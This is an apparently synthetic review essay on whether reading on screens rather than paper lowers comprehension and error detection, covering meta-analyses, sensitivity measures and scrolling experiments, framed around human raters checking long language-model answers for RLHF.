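# Reading on Screen and on Paper, and the Detection of Errors in Long Documents

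## How comprehension and error detection are measured on screen and paper

Screen inferiority means that people score lower when they read a text on a screen than when they read the same text on paper. Researchers have looked for it since the early 1980s, mostly with two kinds of test. People either read a passage and then answer questions about it, or search a text for errors the experimenter has inserted. On average, readers understand a text slightly less well on a screen, but experiments on finding errors have given mixed results.

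The question matters in practice to developers of large language models, the AI systems that write text in reply to a prompt. Developers pay people to judge the models' answers on screen, and use these judgements to train new models and test finished ones. Some answers run to several pages. If a rater overlooks a wrong figure on the third page, the answer is recorded as a good one. If reading on screen causes some of these misses, printing the longest answers would be a cheap remedy. Otherwise, developers would do better to look at how much time raters get or how long the answers are.

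Developers usually use ratings to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. They then adjust the language model until it writes answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one shown, so both may be wrong. AI models also do some of this judging, at less than a cent per judgement, while a human judgement costs a dollar or more. Nobody outside the leading labs knows the exact balance of human and AI judgements, but the labs still treat human judgements as a competitive advantage.

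Training also tends to amplify whatever raters reward. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reviews evidence that models write longer answers after such training because raters prefer them. As a result, raters have to find errors in longer documents.

### Three tasks for a reader

A comprehension test measures what a reader has understood from a text. *Don't throw away your printed books* (Delgado, Vargas and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies. It separated questions about specific details from questions that require an inference, and noted whether readers could go back to the text while answering. All of these tests require understanding the text, but a reader can do that without noticing many errors, such as a repeated "the", that don't affect its meaning.

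In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) tracked people's eyes while they read single sentences for meaning and then while they checked sentences for misspellings. In one experiment the misspellings were non-words, such as "trcak" for "track". Readers checking for these slowed down on rare words more than they did in ordinary reading, but a word's predictability from its context mattered no more than in ordinary reading. In another experiment the misspellings were real words, such as "trial" for "trail", and predictability mattered more. People evidently adjust how they read to the kind of error they expect, so a medium that hampers one way of reading could leave another unaffected.

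Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) found such adjustments on whole pages. Spell checking was slower and more uniform than regular reading. When people read thoroughly, they reread more and scored higher on comprehension.

A person who gives an overall rating has no set questions to answer or errors to count, and must combine correctness, clarity, completeness and tone into a single score or choice. Lambert gives the example of a five-point scale whose top mark goes to an answer that is correct, clear and notably helpful. The rater must then decide how to score a clear and helpful answer with one wrong date. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct such judgements on the spot, and that time pressure encourages snap ones. Raters may also understand "helpful" differently, with one taking it to mean informative and another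 emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between answers of plainly different quality probably rest on stable preferences.

Overall judgements can be informative. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human annotators recovered the quality differences that the researchers had built into the outputs better and faster by comparing outputs than by using checklists written by experts. But by one estimate, about 66% of the annotators' advantage over chance was associated with the length of the outputs, so a good part of their success may not have come from checking the content. Overall judgements can also disagree with scores on specific criteria. In a small evaluation in *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026), two annotators scored four systems' answers to 27 questions for completeness, factual grounding and legal correctness, and separately ranked the answers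 as wholes. The system with the best scores on the criteria did not have the best average rank.

These differences limit how far a result on one task applies to another. A reader may follow an argument perfectly but miss every misspelling in it, and a proofreader looking for misspellings may finish with little idea of what the argument was. Ratings are also hard to interpret because a rater may notice an error but forgive it if the rest of the answer is good, and the score alone does not show whether the rater missed the error or forgave it. Evidence that people understand less on a screen is therefore only weak evidence that raters miss more errors there. Proofreading experiments provide more direct evidence, though their participants know that they are looking for errors and usually know what kind.

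### Surface and semantic errors

The following invented paragraph contains three planted errors, that is, errors put there so that someone can count the misses.

> The Harrow Street bridge opened in 1962. It carried cars and trams until 1987, when engineers found cracks in the the northern pier and closed it. The city reopend the bridge two years later for pedestrians only. Because trams could now cross the river there again, the council dropped its plan for a second bridge.

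The repeated "the" and the misspelt "reopend" are surface errors, visible in the wording itself. The last sentence contains a semantic error, which a reader can notice only by understanding the text. Its spelling and grammar are correct, but trams cannot cross a bridge that is open only to pedestrians. To notice this, the reader has to remember a fact from an earlier sentence, which in a long document may be ten pages back.

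Because "trial" is a real word, a reader must understand the sentence to notice that it should be "trail", but that one sentence is enough. Shafto's *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* distinguishes errors within a single word from contextual errors, which readers can find only by integrating several words and which demand more attention. Schotter and colleagues' readers caught 89% of the non-words and 81% of the wrong words. The conditions were easy, since readers saw one sentence at a time and answered a question about spelling after each.

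Neither category covers a plain error of fact. Suppose the paragraph says the bridge opened in 1962, but it really opened in 1961. Nothing else in the paragraph conflicts with 1962, so even the most careful reader would miss the error unless they already knew the date or looked it up. Many errors in the outputs of language models are of this kind. The choice between screen and paper can hardly affect whether readers catch them, except by making it easier or harder to look things up.

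Proofreading experiments mostly test surface errors. Vitello (2022), in *What impacts success in proofreading?*, reviewed 26 experiments that compared screen and paper and found that almost all of them planted spelling errors, alone or with errors of grammar, punctuation or formatting. One study used semantic errors instead, and another swapped in rhyming words, such as "fake" for "cake". The density of errors ranged from about one every 15 words to one every 170. Readers who meet an error in nearly every line soon learn to expect more, whereas a person rating a model's output doesn't know whether it contains any.

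### Detection rate, false alarms and sensitivity

The detection rate is the share of planted errors that a reader reports. It is the obvious measure of proofreading accuracy, but it does not count false alarms, so a reader who marked every sentence as faulty would score 100%.

To guard against this, a researcher also counts false alarms, the correct passages that a reader reports as errors. Take a text of 100 sentences, of which 20 contain one planted error each and 80 are correct, and two readers who check it:

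| | Faulty sentences reported | Correct sentences reported | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 60% | 5% | 1.90 |
| Reader B | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |

On detection rate alone B is much the better proofreader. But half of B's 32 reports are wrong, against a quarter of A's 16. The last column combines the two rates in the sensitivity index:

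d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is also called the hit rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Reader A's d′ is therefore 0.25 + 1.64, which comes to 1.90 when the z values are not rounded first. A reader who reports faulty and correct sentences at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however many sentences they report.

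The formula is based on a model in which every sentence gives the reader some sense that something is wrong. This sense is stronger on average for faulty sentences, and the reader reports an error when it passes a threshold. d′ is the difference between the averages for faulty and correct sentences, in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms but does not change d′. If reader A had been as ready to report errors as B, with false alarms on 20% of the correct sentences, A would have caught about 17 of the 20 errors, one more than B.

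A medium can change people's threshold for reporting errors without changing what they notice. For example, if marking an error takes one pen stroke on paper but three clicks on a screen, readers may mark only the errors they are sure of on the screen. The detection rate there would then be lower even though they noticed just as many errors. Vitello found that participants indicated errors differently on the two media in four of the earliest experiments in her review. In most later experiments, participants reported errors aloud in both conditions, which is a fairer comparison but unlike real proofreading.

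False alarms are common. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers checked short highlights against the longer descriptions they were based on and marked errors. Experts inspected a sample of the marks and found that slightly over half were false alarms. The researchers suspected that workers who could not quickly find a piece of information in a long description had marked it as wrong. Only 24% of the workers had passed the attention checks, so this false alarm rate is probably near the high end. People can also accept false alarms raised by others. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), translation raters reviewed existing error marks, some of them artificial. On average the raters removed most of the artificial marks, but a minority often kept them.

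Fields use different terms for missed errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged under time limits whether a model's output was correct. The paper uses "false positive" for a wrong output that a person approved, which a proofreader would call a missed error.

d′ is also harder to calculate for long documents, because the researcher has to decide what counts as one correct passage in running text. Schotter and colleagues avoided this problem by having readers answer yes or no for every sentence (mean d′ was 3.05 for non-words and 2.53 for wrong words). If the 80 correct sentences above contain 1,600 words, reader A's four false alarms are a rate of 5% by sentence but 0.25% by word, so the same performance gives a d′ of either 1.90 or 3.06. Values from different experiments are comparable only when they use the same unit.

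Reading speed also complicates the measurement of accuracy. Most of the experiments Vitello reviewed recorded how fast people read, and many did not require them to finish the text in the time allowed. When a reader doesn't finish, the researcher has to decide whether to count errors on the unread pages as misses.

### Comparing the two media

Comprehension studies use different texts and tests, so a difference of three points in one cannot be set directly beside a difference of three points in another. Hedges' g puts them on a common scale:

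g = J × (mean score on screen − mean score on paper) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within the two groups. J corrects for small samples and is roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of readers. With 40 readers, it shrinks the result by 2%. A negative g means that readers did better on paper.

Delgado and colleagues estimated the average difference in comprehension at g = −0.21. On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is a gap of about three points in favor of paper. A randomly chosen screen reader would outscore a randomly chosen paper reader about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. This calculation assumes that scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The difference between two randomly drawn scores then has a standard deviation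 √2 times that of a single score, so the probability is the area under the standard normal curve below −0.21/√2, or about −0.15. These figures can't be converted into a number of missed errors, because the scores come from questions about the text.

In a between-participant design, each person reads on only one medium, so chance differences in reading skill between the groups add noise to the comparison. In a within-participant design, each person reads on both, which removes those differences, but practice or tiredness from the first medium can affect results on the second and bias the comparison unless the experimenter varies the order. Delgado and colleagues analysed the two designs separately.

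Heterogeneity is variation between the results of studies beyond what chance in selecting participants would produce. A moderator is a feature of a study, such as a time limit, that is associated with the size of the gap between screen and paper. A meta-analysis can't establish that a time limit causes the gap to change, because studies with time limits may also differ in other ways from self-paced studies, where readers take as long as they like. Testing the cause requires an experiment that varies the time limit itself.

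## The overall comprehension gap in the 2018 meta-analysis

Delgado and colleagues calculated their average of −0.21 only from studies in which people read comparable texts on paper and on a screen, silently and alone, in a language they used every day. The text on screen had to be linear, with no hyperlinks or web pages to navigate, and had to match the printed version in content, structure and images. Computers, tablets, e-readers and phones all counted as screens. The search found 1,840 records, and 54 studies from 2000 to 2017 met the conditions. Some of these compared several groups or devices, which made 76 comparisons in all.

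### The average and the variation around it

Four of the 54 studies supplied 165,778 of the 171,055 participants. The largest, a New Zealand report on a school reading test, included about 154,600 pupils and did not assign them to paper or screen at random. If every participant had counted equally, the result would have mostly reflected that one report. Delgado and colleagues instead used a random-effects model, which assumes that each study has its own true gap and so limits the influence of very large samples. By a rough calculation from their published figures, a comparison with 80,000 pupils counted only about three times as much as one with 70 students. The average was −0.22 without the four large studies, and it stayed between −0.22 and −0.20 when any single comparison was left out of the full set.

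The between-participant studies averaged −0.21, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.28 to −0.14, after the researchers removed two outliers. The 16 within-participant studies had the same average, with a wider interval of −0.37 to −0.06. Since the two designs are open to different biases, a flaw in one of them is unlikely to have produced the gap.

A confidence interval shows the precision of the estimated average gap, but the gap may also differ between groups of readers. Delgado and colleagues therefore calculated a prediction interval, the range that should contain the true gap in 95% of comparable populations. It ran from −0.56 to 0.14, so some groups probably do much worse on a screen and others slightly better. If the true gaps follow a normal distribution, about one population in nine does no worse on a screen. The within-participant studies varied even more, with a prediction interval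 from −0.90 to 0.47. An organization therefore can't assume that its staff's comprehension is 0.21 standard deviations lower when they read on screens.

The average would be too large if researchers tended to publish only studies that favored paper. To guard against this, Delgado and colleagues also looked for theses, reports and conference papers, which supplied 17 of the 56 between-participant comparisons left after removing outliers. Effects in published and unpublished work did not differ significantly (p = .71), and the average without the unpublished work was −0.19. When publication is selective, small studies usually report larger effects than big ones. Egger's regression, which tests for this pattern, was not significant (p = .39).

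They also estimated that it would take 1,727 missing comparisons with no effect to cancel the result. This is the weakest of the checks because it assumes that the missing results average zero. Far fewer missing results would cancel the gap if they favored screens. The unpublished theses and reports are better evidence because they show what some of the less visible studies found. The analysis left out ten other eligible studies because their data were incomplete or unsuitable.

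Delgado and colleagues accept that −0.21 is small by the usual standards in psychology, but argue that it matters in education. Reading comprehension grows by about 0.32 standard deviations a year in elementary school, so the gap equals about two thirds of a year's progress. But yearly growth falls from 0.55 in grade 1 to 0.08 in grade 6, so the same gap could equal less than five months of progress or more than two and a half years, depending on the grade. The comparison is also limited because a year's growth is a lasting gain in ability, while a reader who scores lower on a screen today may do perfectly well on paper tomorrow.

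### Other syntheses

Kong, Seo and Zhai's *Comparison of reading performance on screen and on paper* (2018) also found an average of −0.21 for comprehension, from 17 studies, and no significant difference in reading speed. But as Delgado and colleagues point out, the tasks in those studies included proofreading and readers' judgements of their own comprehension. Some participants were also reading in a second language. The average is therefore not a clean estimate for either comprehension or error detection.

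Salmerón, Altamura and colleagues report in *Reading comprehension on handheld devices vs. on paper* that Virginia Clinton's 2019 meta-analysis found a gap of −0.25. Readers learned more from paper in 29 of its 33 laboratory studies, though the average benefit was small (The Hechinger Report, 2019). Herold (2019) adds in *Reading & Literacy Report Roundup* that those reading on paper did not need more time to get their better scores.

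In a 2024 update to his 2018 post *Is Comprehension Better with Digital Text* on the blog Shanahan on Literacy, the reading researcher Timothy Shanahan counted seven meta-analyses since 2018, all but one of which favored paper. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they cover much the same years and include many of the same experiments. Older syntheses of school tests were also less consistent. Delgado and colleagues report that one from 2007 found an advantage for paper of only 0.08, and that another from 2008 found no difference in its eight reading studies.

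The newest syntheses cover narrower questions. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2026), in *Decoding digital reading*, compared several devices and formats and found no reliable gap when readers did not have to scroll. Shen (2025), in *Distractions in digital reading*, pooled 32 studies of how distractors affect comprehension in digital environments, rather than how screens compare with paper. The studies behind the −0.21 gap used plain texts without links, so they leave out much of what distracts readers on an ordinary computer.

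### Genre, device and publication year

Because the gap varied so much between studies, Delgado and colleagues looked for moderators among the between-participant comparisons. These are the results that bear most on people who check documents:

| Feature of the study | Comparisons | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational texts | 34 | −0.27 | −0.36 to −0.18 |
| Narrative texts | 7 | 0.01 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
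| Both genres | 10 | −0.30 | −0.40 to −0.21 |
| Computer | 42 | −0.23 | −0.31 to −0.15 |
| Handheld device | 14 | −0.12 | −0.27 to 0.03 |
| Grades 1 to 6 | 8 | −0.19 | −0.35 to −0.03 |
| Grades 7 to 12 | 8 | −0.15 | −0.29 to −0.02 |
| Undergraduates | 36 | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 |
| Text available during the questions | 16 | −0.18 | −0.29 to −0.07 |
| Text not available during the questions | 33 | −0.26 | −0.37 to −0.16 |

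The 2018 meta-analysis tested 14 moderators. Three were significant: genre, publication year and whether readers had a time limit. Each had a p-value of about .03 or .04. Even if none of the 14 had a real effect, there would be a roughly even chance of at least one result that strong. None of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for so many tests, so a moderator deserves more trust if other research supports it.

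Some evidence of this kind supports an effect of genre. *No Negative Effects of Reading on Screen on Comprehension of Narrative Texts* (Schwabe, Lind and colleagues, 2022) pooled 32 comparisons with 2,239 readers and found similar comprehension on the two media. Delgado and colleagues suggest that informational texts are harder, with more specialized vocabulary and fewer links to everyday knowledge, so careless reading harms comprehension more. A long answer about tax law or a drug's side effects is an informational text, so −0.27 would be a better starting point for raters than the overall average.

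But the result for studies that used both genres doesn't fit this explanation well. If stories produced no gap, mixing them with informational texts should have given a gap between zero and the one for informational texts alone, but it was −0.30. Only three of the included studies compared the genres directly, and two of them found that genre made no difference to the gap. On handheld devices, Salmerón and colleagues found a larger gap for narratives (−0.21) than for expository texts (−0.08), although the difference could easily be chance. It is reasonable to expect some gap for informational texts, but it is less certain that stories produce none.

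The difference between computers and handheld devices was not significant in the 2018 data. The table does not show that only computers cause a problem. Although the interval for computers excludes zero and the one for handheld devices does not, the two overlap widely, and the handheld figure rests on only 14 comparisons. Salmerón and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the 2018 meta-analysis, followed this up with an analysis of 49 studies from 2010 to 2022 that compared paper with tablets or e-readers. About half of these studies had not appeared in any earlier review. The average gap was −0.11 in between-participant studies and −0.10 in within-participant studies, roughly half the size of the gap in syntheses dominated by computers.

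The between-participant average depends on the exclusion of two outliers. When Salmerón and colleagues included them, the gap shrank to −0.07 and was no longer significant. The apparent consistency of the within-participant studies is weak evidence that the gap is the same everywhere, because it depends on an assumed correlation. None of these studies had reported how strongly a person's score on paper correlated with the same person's score on a screen, so Salmerón and colleagues assumed a value of about .10, where Delgado and colleagues had used .70. A low value makes the differences between studies look smaller relative to chance.

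With handheld devices, the gap was −0.23 both among undergraduates and among people tested individually, while school pupils and people tested in groups showed no gap on average. Adult raters who work alone are more like the first two groups. The effects of education level and test setting are hard to separate, though, because researchers often test pupils together in classrooms and undergraduates one by one in laboratories. The result for pupils is also doubtful, because the only two comparisons with large representative samples, from fourth and eighth grade, both favored paper.

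In the 2018 meta-analysis, the gap grew by about 0.01 a year, which would add up to 0.17 between 2000 and 2017. Delgado and colleagues had compared two opposing predictions. If people do worse on screens because they lack practice, the gap should shrink as each generation grows up with more devices. The shallowing hypothesis predicts that the gap will grow, because people who spend their time on quick exchanges, such as messages and social media posts, come to read everything on a screen in the same hurried way. Delgado and colleagues concluded that experience alone would not eliminate the disadvantage of screens, and they saw the trend as consistent with shallowing.

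The first conclusion is fair, because nothing in the data suggests that the gap was closing by 2017. The case for shallowing is much weaker, because the year of publication is only a stand-in for readers' experience and the studies changed over the period. In the appendix to the meta-analysis, undergraduates were the readers in six of the 16 comparisons up to 2010 and in 31 of the 42 after that, counting the outliers. The gap was also larger among undergraduates than among school pupils. On the averages in the table, this change in readers alone would widen the gap by about 0.04 between the two periods, around half of what the trend implies. This is a rough estimate, as the difference between age groups was not significant. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that the publication date is a crude measure, and that they had too few studies to follow each age group over time.

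The 2018 meta-analysis also reports that publication year explained 64% of the variation between studies. Sample size explained 42% by the same measure even though it was not a significant moderator, so neither percentage should carry much weight.

Other syntheses did not find that the gap was growing. Kong, Seo and Zhai found signs that it was shrinking, but the change was not significant. Salmerón and colleagues found no change on handheld devices between 2010 and 2022. They suggest that tablets may be less prone to the effect, or that the gap grew when social media first spread, before their data begin. For now, the evidence for a growing gap comes from one analysis, in which the kind of reader studied also changed over the years.

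### Tests with the text in view

In many comprehension tests, readers no longer have the text when they answer the questions, so a lower score after reading on a screen could come from poorer understanding or poorer memory. Someone checking a document can go back to any sentence. The closest equivalent in the 2018 data is open testing, Delgado and colleagues' term for tests that let readers return to the text while they answer.

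The gap was −0.18 with open testing, where readers had the text at hand, and −0.26 without it. Access to the text did not remove the gap, since even the smaller figure differs reliably from zero. It is unclear whether access reduced the gap, because the difference of 0.08 was not significant and the published intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.15 in either direction. Access could therefore remove most of the gap, make no difference, or widen it a little.

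The two sets of studies also had different readers. At least 12 of the 16 open-test comparisons involved school pupils, according to the appendix, while 31 of the 33 others involved undergraduates or older adults. Pupils had a smaller gap than undergraduates across the whole meta-analysis, so the smaller gap on open tests may reflect who took them. If so, adults with the text in view could have a gap closer to −0.26.

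In at least ten of the open-test comparisons, the screen group read the text and answered the questions on screen, while the paper group did both on paper. Part of the gap may therefore come from answering, for instance from moving back and forth between a question and the passage in a single window. This is less of a drawback for predicting how raters perform, because they also read and score on the same screen. But printing the document while leaving the scoring form on the computer might not close the whole gap.

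Another reason for caution is that nearly two thirds of the between-participant comparisons involved undergraduates, and only three involved graduates or professionals, too few for a separate estimate. There is also little data on younger readers. In *Effects of Medium, Text Structure and Participant Characteristics on Reading Comprehension*, Tuechler and Cain report that only 13 of the 54 studies included readers aged 9 to 12, and they describe the results of those 13 as contradictory. An experienced rater or editor who reads on a screen all day may differ from a student in a one-hour experiment, but the data do not show in which direction.

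Delgado and colleagues did not find that screens interfered more with inference than with understanding stated details. The gap was −0.26 for questions about details stated in the text and −0.21 for tests that required inferences, alone or along with questions about details. Finding a semantic error usually takes an inference, so a larger gap on inferential tests would have made semantic errors a particular concern. The test was coarse, however, as only nine comparisons used purely factual questions and only three used purely inferential ones.

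Even an open test is easier than checking in that the reader knows from each question what to look for, and often roughly where. A checker has to notice unprompted that a sentence deserves a second look. The right answer to a comprehension question is also the one that agrees with the passage, so a reader can get full marks by believing everything in it, while a rater who believed everything in a model's answer would miss every error.

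## Scrolling and text length in the 2026 network meta-analysis

Checking a long document on a screen often means scrolling. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger examined whether scrolling affects comprehension, using 79 effect sizes from 56 studies that compared paper, tablets, e-readers, computers and smartphones. When readers had to scroll, comprehension was 0.35 to 0.48 standard deviations higher on paper than on the digital devices. When they did not, it was 0.03 to 0.12 higher, and none of these differences was reliable. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, readers would score five to seven points higher on paper if the digital text required scrolling, and less than two points higher if it did not.

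If scrolling itself causes the gap, a developer who wants raters to understand long answers better could split the answers into pages on the screen instead of printing them. But studies with scrolling may also differ from the rest in other ways.

### How a network meta-analysis compares devices

Delgado and colleagues had grouped all screens together and compared them with paper. A network meta-analysis treats each device separately, and can also use studies without a paper group, such as a comparison of tablets with phones. Suppose paper beats tablets by 0.10 in one set of studies and beats phones by 0.30 in another. Subtraction gives an indirect estimate that tablets beat phones by 0.20, even if no study has compared the two. If other studies have compared them directly and found a difference of 0.10, the network estimate falls between 0.10 and 0.20, closer to whichever figure is more precise.

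An indirect estimate is less certain than either of the two estimates it is based on, because it combines the errors of both. If each has a standard error of 0.10, the standard error of their difference is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.14. The 95% interval for the tablets' advantage then runs from −0.08 to 0.48.

The subtraction also makes the strong assumption that the two sets of studies are alike in everything else that affects the gap. On handheld devices, Salmerón and colleagues found a gap among undergraduates but none on average among school pupils. If researchers mostly tested tablets on school pupils and phones on undergraduates, tablets would look better than phones even if the devices were equally good.

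In the 2026 ranking, paper came first, followed by tablets, e-readers, computers and smartphones. A tablet without scrolling ranked highest among the digital formats. The ranking does not show the size of the differences, which were small between paper and all the devices when readers did not scroll. The evidence for some formats is probably limited. Four devices with and without scrolling make eight combinations, which would have about ten effect sizes each if they were evenly spread. The spread is probably uneven, because few texts fit on a phone's screen.

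### What else differs when readers scroll

Studies with scrolling tend to have longer texts, since a text of 3,000 words doesn't fit on a computer screen as one of 200 does. They also tend to involve different devices, because phones show little text at a time while e-readers usually display pages. The age of the studies may matter too. Screens, software and readers' habits changed while researchers were running these comparisons, and Delgado and colleagues found larger gaps between screen and paper in later studies.

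Genre could have a similar effect. The 2018 averages were −0.27 for informational texts and 0.01 for narratives. Suppose that scrolling makes no difference, but that 90% of the studies with scrolling used informational texts and the rest used stories, while the studies without scrolling were evenly split. The average gap would then be about −0.24 with scrolling and −0.13 without it. These percentages are invented, but the resulting gaps nearly match those Delgado and colleagues found when they tested scrolling as a moderator, which were −0.25 with scrolling and −0.13 without.

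That difference of 0.12 was not significant, but the two syntheses agree better than their conclusions suggest. Both found a small gap without scrolling and a larger one with it. Delgado and colleagues' p-values imply a margin of error of up to about 0.2 in either direction, so their data are compatible with scrolling adding nothing to the gap or as much as 0.3. The 2026 averages imply that it adds between 0.23 and 0.45, and the lower part of that range is compatible with both analyses.

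The two syntheses differ on how much worse readers do when they scroll, perhaps partly because they cover different studies. The 2018 search ended in May 2017, when research on phones and tablets was still scarce. Delgado and colleagues also had to exclude from this test any study that did not report whether readers scrolled. And an average across all screens can hide a large deficit on one device, whereas a network meta-analysis estimates each device separately.

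Text length was not a significant moderator in Delgado and colleagues' 2018 analysis either, which is some evidence that length does not fully explain the effect of scrolling. They counted texts of at least 1,000 words as long, which gave 22 comparisons with short texts and 26 with long ones, according to Salmerón and colleagues. The result is much weaker evidence about very long documents, because 1,000 words fill only two or three printed pages.

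A 2017 review by Singer and Alexander supports the opposite view, that paper has an advantage once texts exceed 500 words or one page. According to Salmerón and colleagues, however, about 92% of the review's 36 studies used texts longer than that. That leaves three studies with shorter texts, too few to show that the advantage begins at that length.

An experiment avoids these problems by giving everyone the same text on the same device and randomly assigning some readers to scroll and others to turn pages.

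### Experiments that had readers scroll or page

Sanchez and Wiley (2009), in *To Scroll or Not To Scroll*, had 40 students read an illustrated text of 2,700 words on the causes of ice ages. Half of them scrolled through it as a single web page. The others read it as 13 pages, one for each section, and clicked to go forward or back. After 15 minutes they all left the text and wrote an essay on what causes ice ages. Two people independently counted how many of five key ideas each essay contained. Students who had scrolled averaged 1.40 ideas, compared with 2.50 for those who had clicked through pages.

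That is a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, several times the average gap between paper and screen. With only 20 students in each group, it is probably an overestimate. A second experiment, with 37 students and a 3,500-word text on the Irish potato famine, supports this. Students who scrolled averaged 3.33 of eight key ideas and those who paged averaged 3.58, a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance.

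In both experiments, the effect of scrolling depended on working memory capacity, which is the ability to keep some information in mind while processing other information. To measure it, students checked simple sums while memorizing letters. Among those who scrolled, students with higher scores wrote better essays, with standardized slopes of 0.54 and 0.57. Among those who paged, the scores made almost no difference. Sanchez and Wiley suggest that scrolling uses up mental capacity, which would harm readers with less of it. But each slope is based on about 20 people. And according to the fitted lines in the second experiment, the readers with the highest capacity did better if they scrolled than if they paged, which extra mental load would not explain.

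Each page of the paged version also ended where a section ended, an advantage that printed documents rarely have. This may have prompted readers to pause and connect the ideas in the section. In an earlier French experiment by Piolat, Roussey and Thunin, every page had the same number of lines, even if that split a section. Readers who paged found information again more easily, but their summaries were not significantly better. Sanchez and Wiley think the interrupted sections may have offset the benefit of paging. If so, ordinary printed pages may help less than the pages in Sanchez and Wiley's study did. Their students also had to read about 180 words a minute in the first experiment and 206 in the second to finish in time, so some slow readers may not have finished.

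A larger Norwegian experiment had no time limit. The researchers randomly assigned 145 university students to read a text of about 1,500 words on the physiology of sexuality, on either a phone or a tablet, and either by scrolling or by swiping through seven pages. The students then explained in writing the similarities and differences between men's and women's sexual responses. The text never compared the two directly, so a good answer had to connect information from different paragraphs. Students who swiped averaged 9.06 out of 22 and those who scrolled averaged 7.86, about 0.3 standard deviations lower. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = .066). The average was 8.14 on phones and 8.78 on tablets, a difference that could also be due to chance. Scrolling did not lower scores reliably more on phones than on tablets.

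Students on tablets enjoyed the text more when they scrolled (3.92 out of 5) than when they paged (3.45). If raters are like these students, asking which format they prefer would be a poor way to find out which helps them understand more.

The Norwegian researchers also recorded the screens to see how often students went back to an earlier page and stayed there for at least two seconds. Students who paged went back 3.5 times on average, and those who scrolled went back 2.5 times (p = .012). However, the students who scrolled went back further, 2.9 pages at a time compared with 2.1. The researchers suggest that these students were searching for passages they could not easily find, or that scrolling was harder to control.

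A simpler reason may be that someone who scrolls can keep the last lines of one page in view while reading the first lines of the next, while someone who pages has to turn back to see them. Scrolling would then remove some of the shortest trips back, which would lower their number and raise their average distance without making any passage harder to reach. Multiplying the average number of trips by their average distance gives roughly seven pages per student in both groups. Fewer trips back are therefore not clear evidence that scrolling discourages people from checking what they have read.

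Other experiments have found no reliable difference. In two that Wästlund and colleagues published in 2008, Swedish students read one 1,000-word text by scrolling and another by paging. They did equally well on multiple-choice questions, although their reaction times to pop-ups suggested that scrolling took more mental effort. Fukaya and colleagues (2011) had Japanese office workers read texts equivalent to about 750 English words on phones. The workers recalled slightly more details when paging, but the difference could have been due to chance.

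These experiments used shorter texts than Sanchez and Wiley's experiment or the Norwegian one, and their tests did not ask for an essay that connected several parts of the text. Scrolling may matter mainly when readers have to make such connections. That fits all the results, but there are too few experiments to separate the effect of a longer text from that of a more demanding test. If scrolling lowers scores on tasks that require these connections, a drop of around 0.3 standard deviations seems plausible, while one of 1.2 does not. None of these comparisons included a paper group, so they can't show that a paged screen is as good as paper.

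### A long story on paper and on a Kindle

Mangen, Olivier and Velay (2019), in *Comparing Comprehension of a Long Text*, compared paper with a screen that needed no scrolling, and used a far longer text. Fifty young adults read a mystery story of about 10,800 words, half of them in a pocket book and half on a Kindle, an e-reader with a paper-like display. Readers turned its pages with buttons, and each page looked the same as in the book. The researchers removed page numbers from both versions and hid the Kindle's progress bar. They wanted to know whether readers use the feel of a book, such as the weight of the pages in each hand, to keep track of where they are.

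Reading took about an hour on both media. The two groups were similarly absorbed in the story and equally good at recognizing words and sentences from it. They also remembered about the same share of its facts, 63.5% on paper and 60.5% on the Kindle. But with 25 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. It would probably have missed a gap as small as the one Delgado and colleagues found, so these similar scores don't show that paper and e-readers are equivalent.

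The differences that did appear all concerned time and order:

| Task | Print | Kindle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about when events happened and how long they lasted | 57.1% correct | 44.0% correct | significant (p < .05) |
| Placing 16 events in the first, middle or last third of the text | better for events in the first third | worse for events in the first third | not significant overall; p < .05 for the first third |
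| Putting 14 events in order | 4.8 pairs in the wrong order | 7.8 pairs in the wrong order | significant (p < .05) |

Fourteen events form 91 pairs, so even the Kindle readers ordered more than 90% of the pairs correctly. People who were better at locating events in the text also tended to be better at putting them in order. In a story told in chronological order, an event's place in the book is a clue to when it happened, so the two abilities could well be connected.

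The evidence is weaker than the table may suggest. The differences in the first and last rows barely reached significance, with p-values of about .048, and the researchers made around a dozen comparisons. They had planned the comparison on questions about time, but the result for the first third of the text is hard to interpret because the effect of the medium did not differ reliably between the three parts. Mangen and colleagues describe the study as largely exploratory. They also note that a poorer sense of order should have made cause and effect harder to follow, yet overall comprehension was similar.

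It is also doubtful that the feel of the book produced the differences. The story filled only 28 pages of a 250-page book, and the rest were blank. The book was 1.8 centimeters thick, so the story's 14 sheets took up about two millimeters, and a reader's left hand would have felt little change between the beginning and the end. The sight of two facing pages, or the ease of turning back several pages at once, may have helped just as much. On an ordinary screen, page numbers or a scroll bar would give readers some of the information that this experiment took away.

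### Fixed positions and looking back

The usual explanation for these results begins with the fact that a sentence on paper stays in one place, for example near the top of a left-hand page about a third of the way through the document. Readers learn some of these positions without trying and form a rough memory of where things are in the text, which researchers call a cognitive map. When someone scrolls, the same sentence can appear at any height on the screen, so its position is no longer a useful cue.

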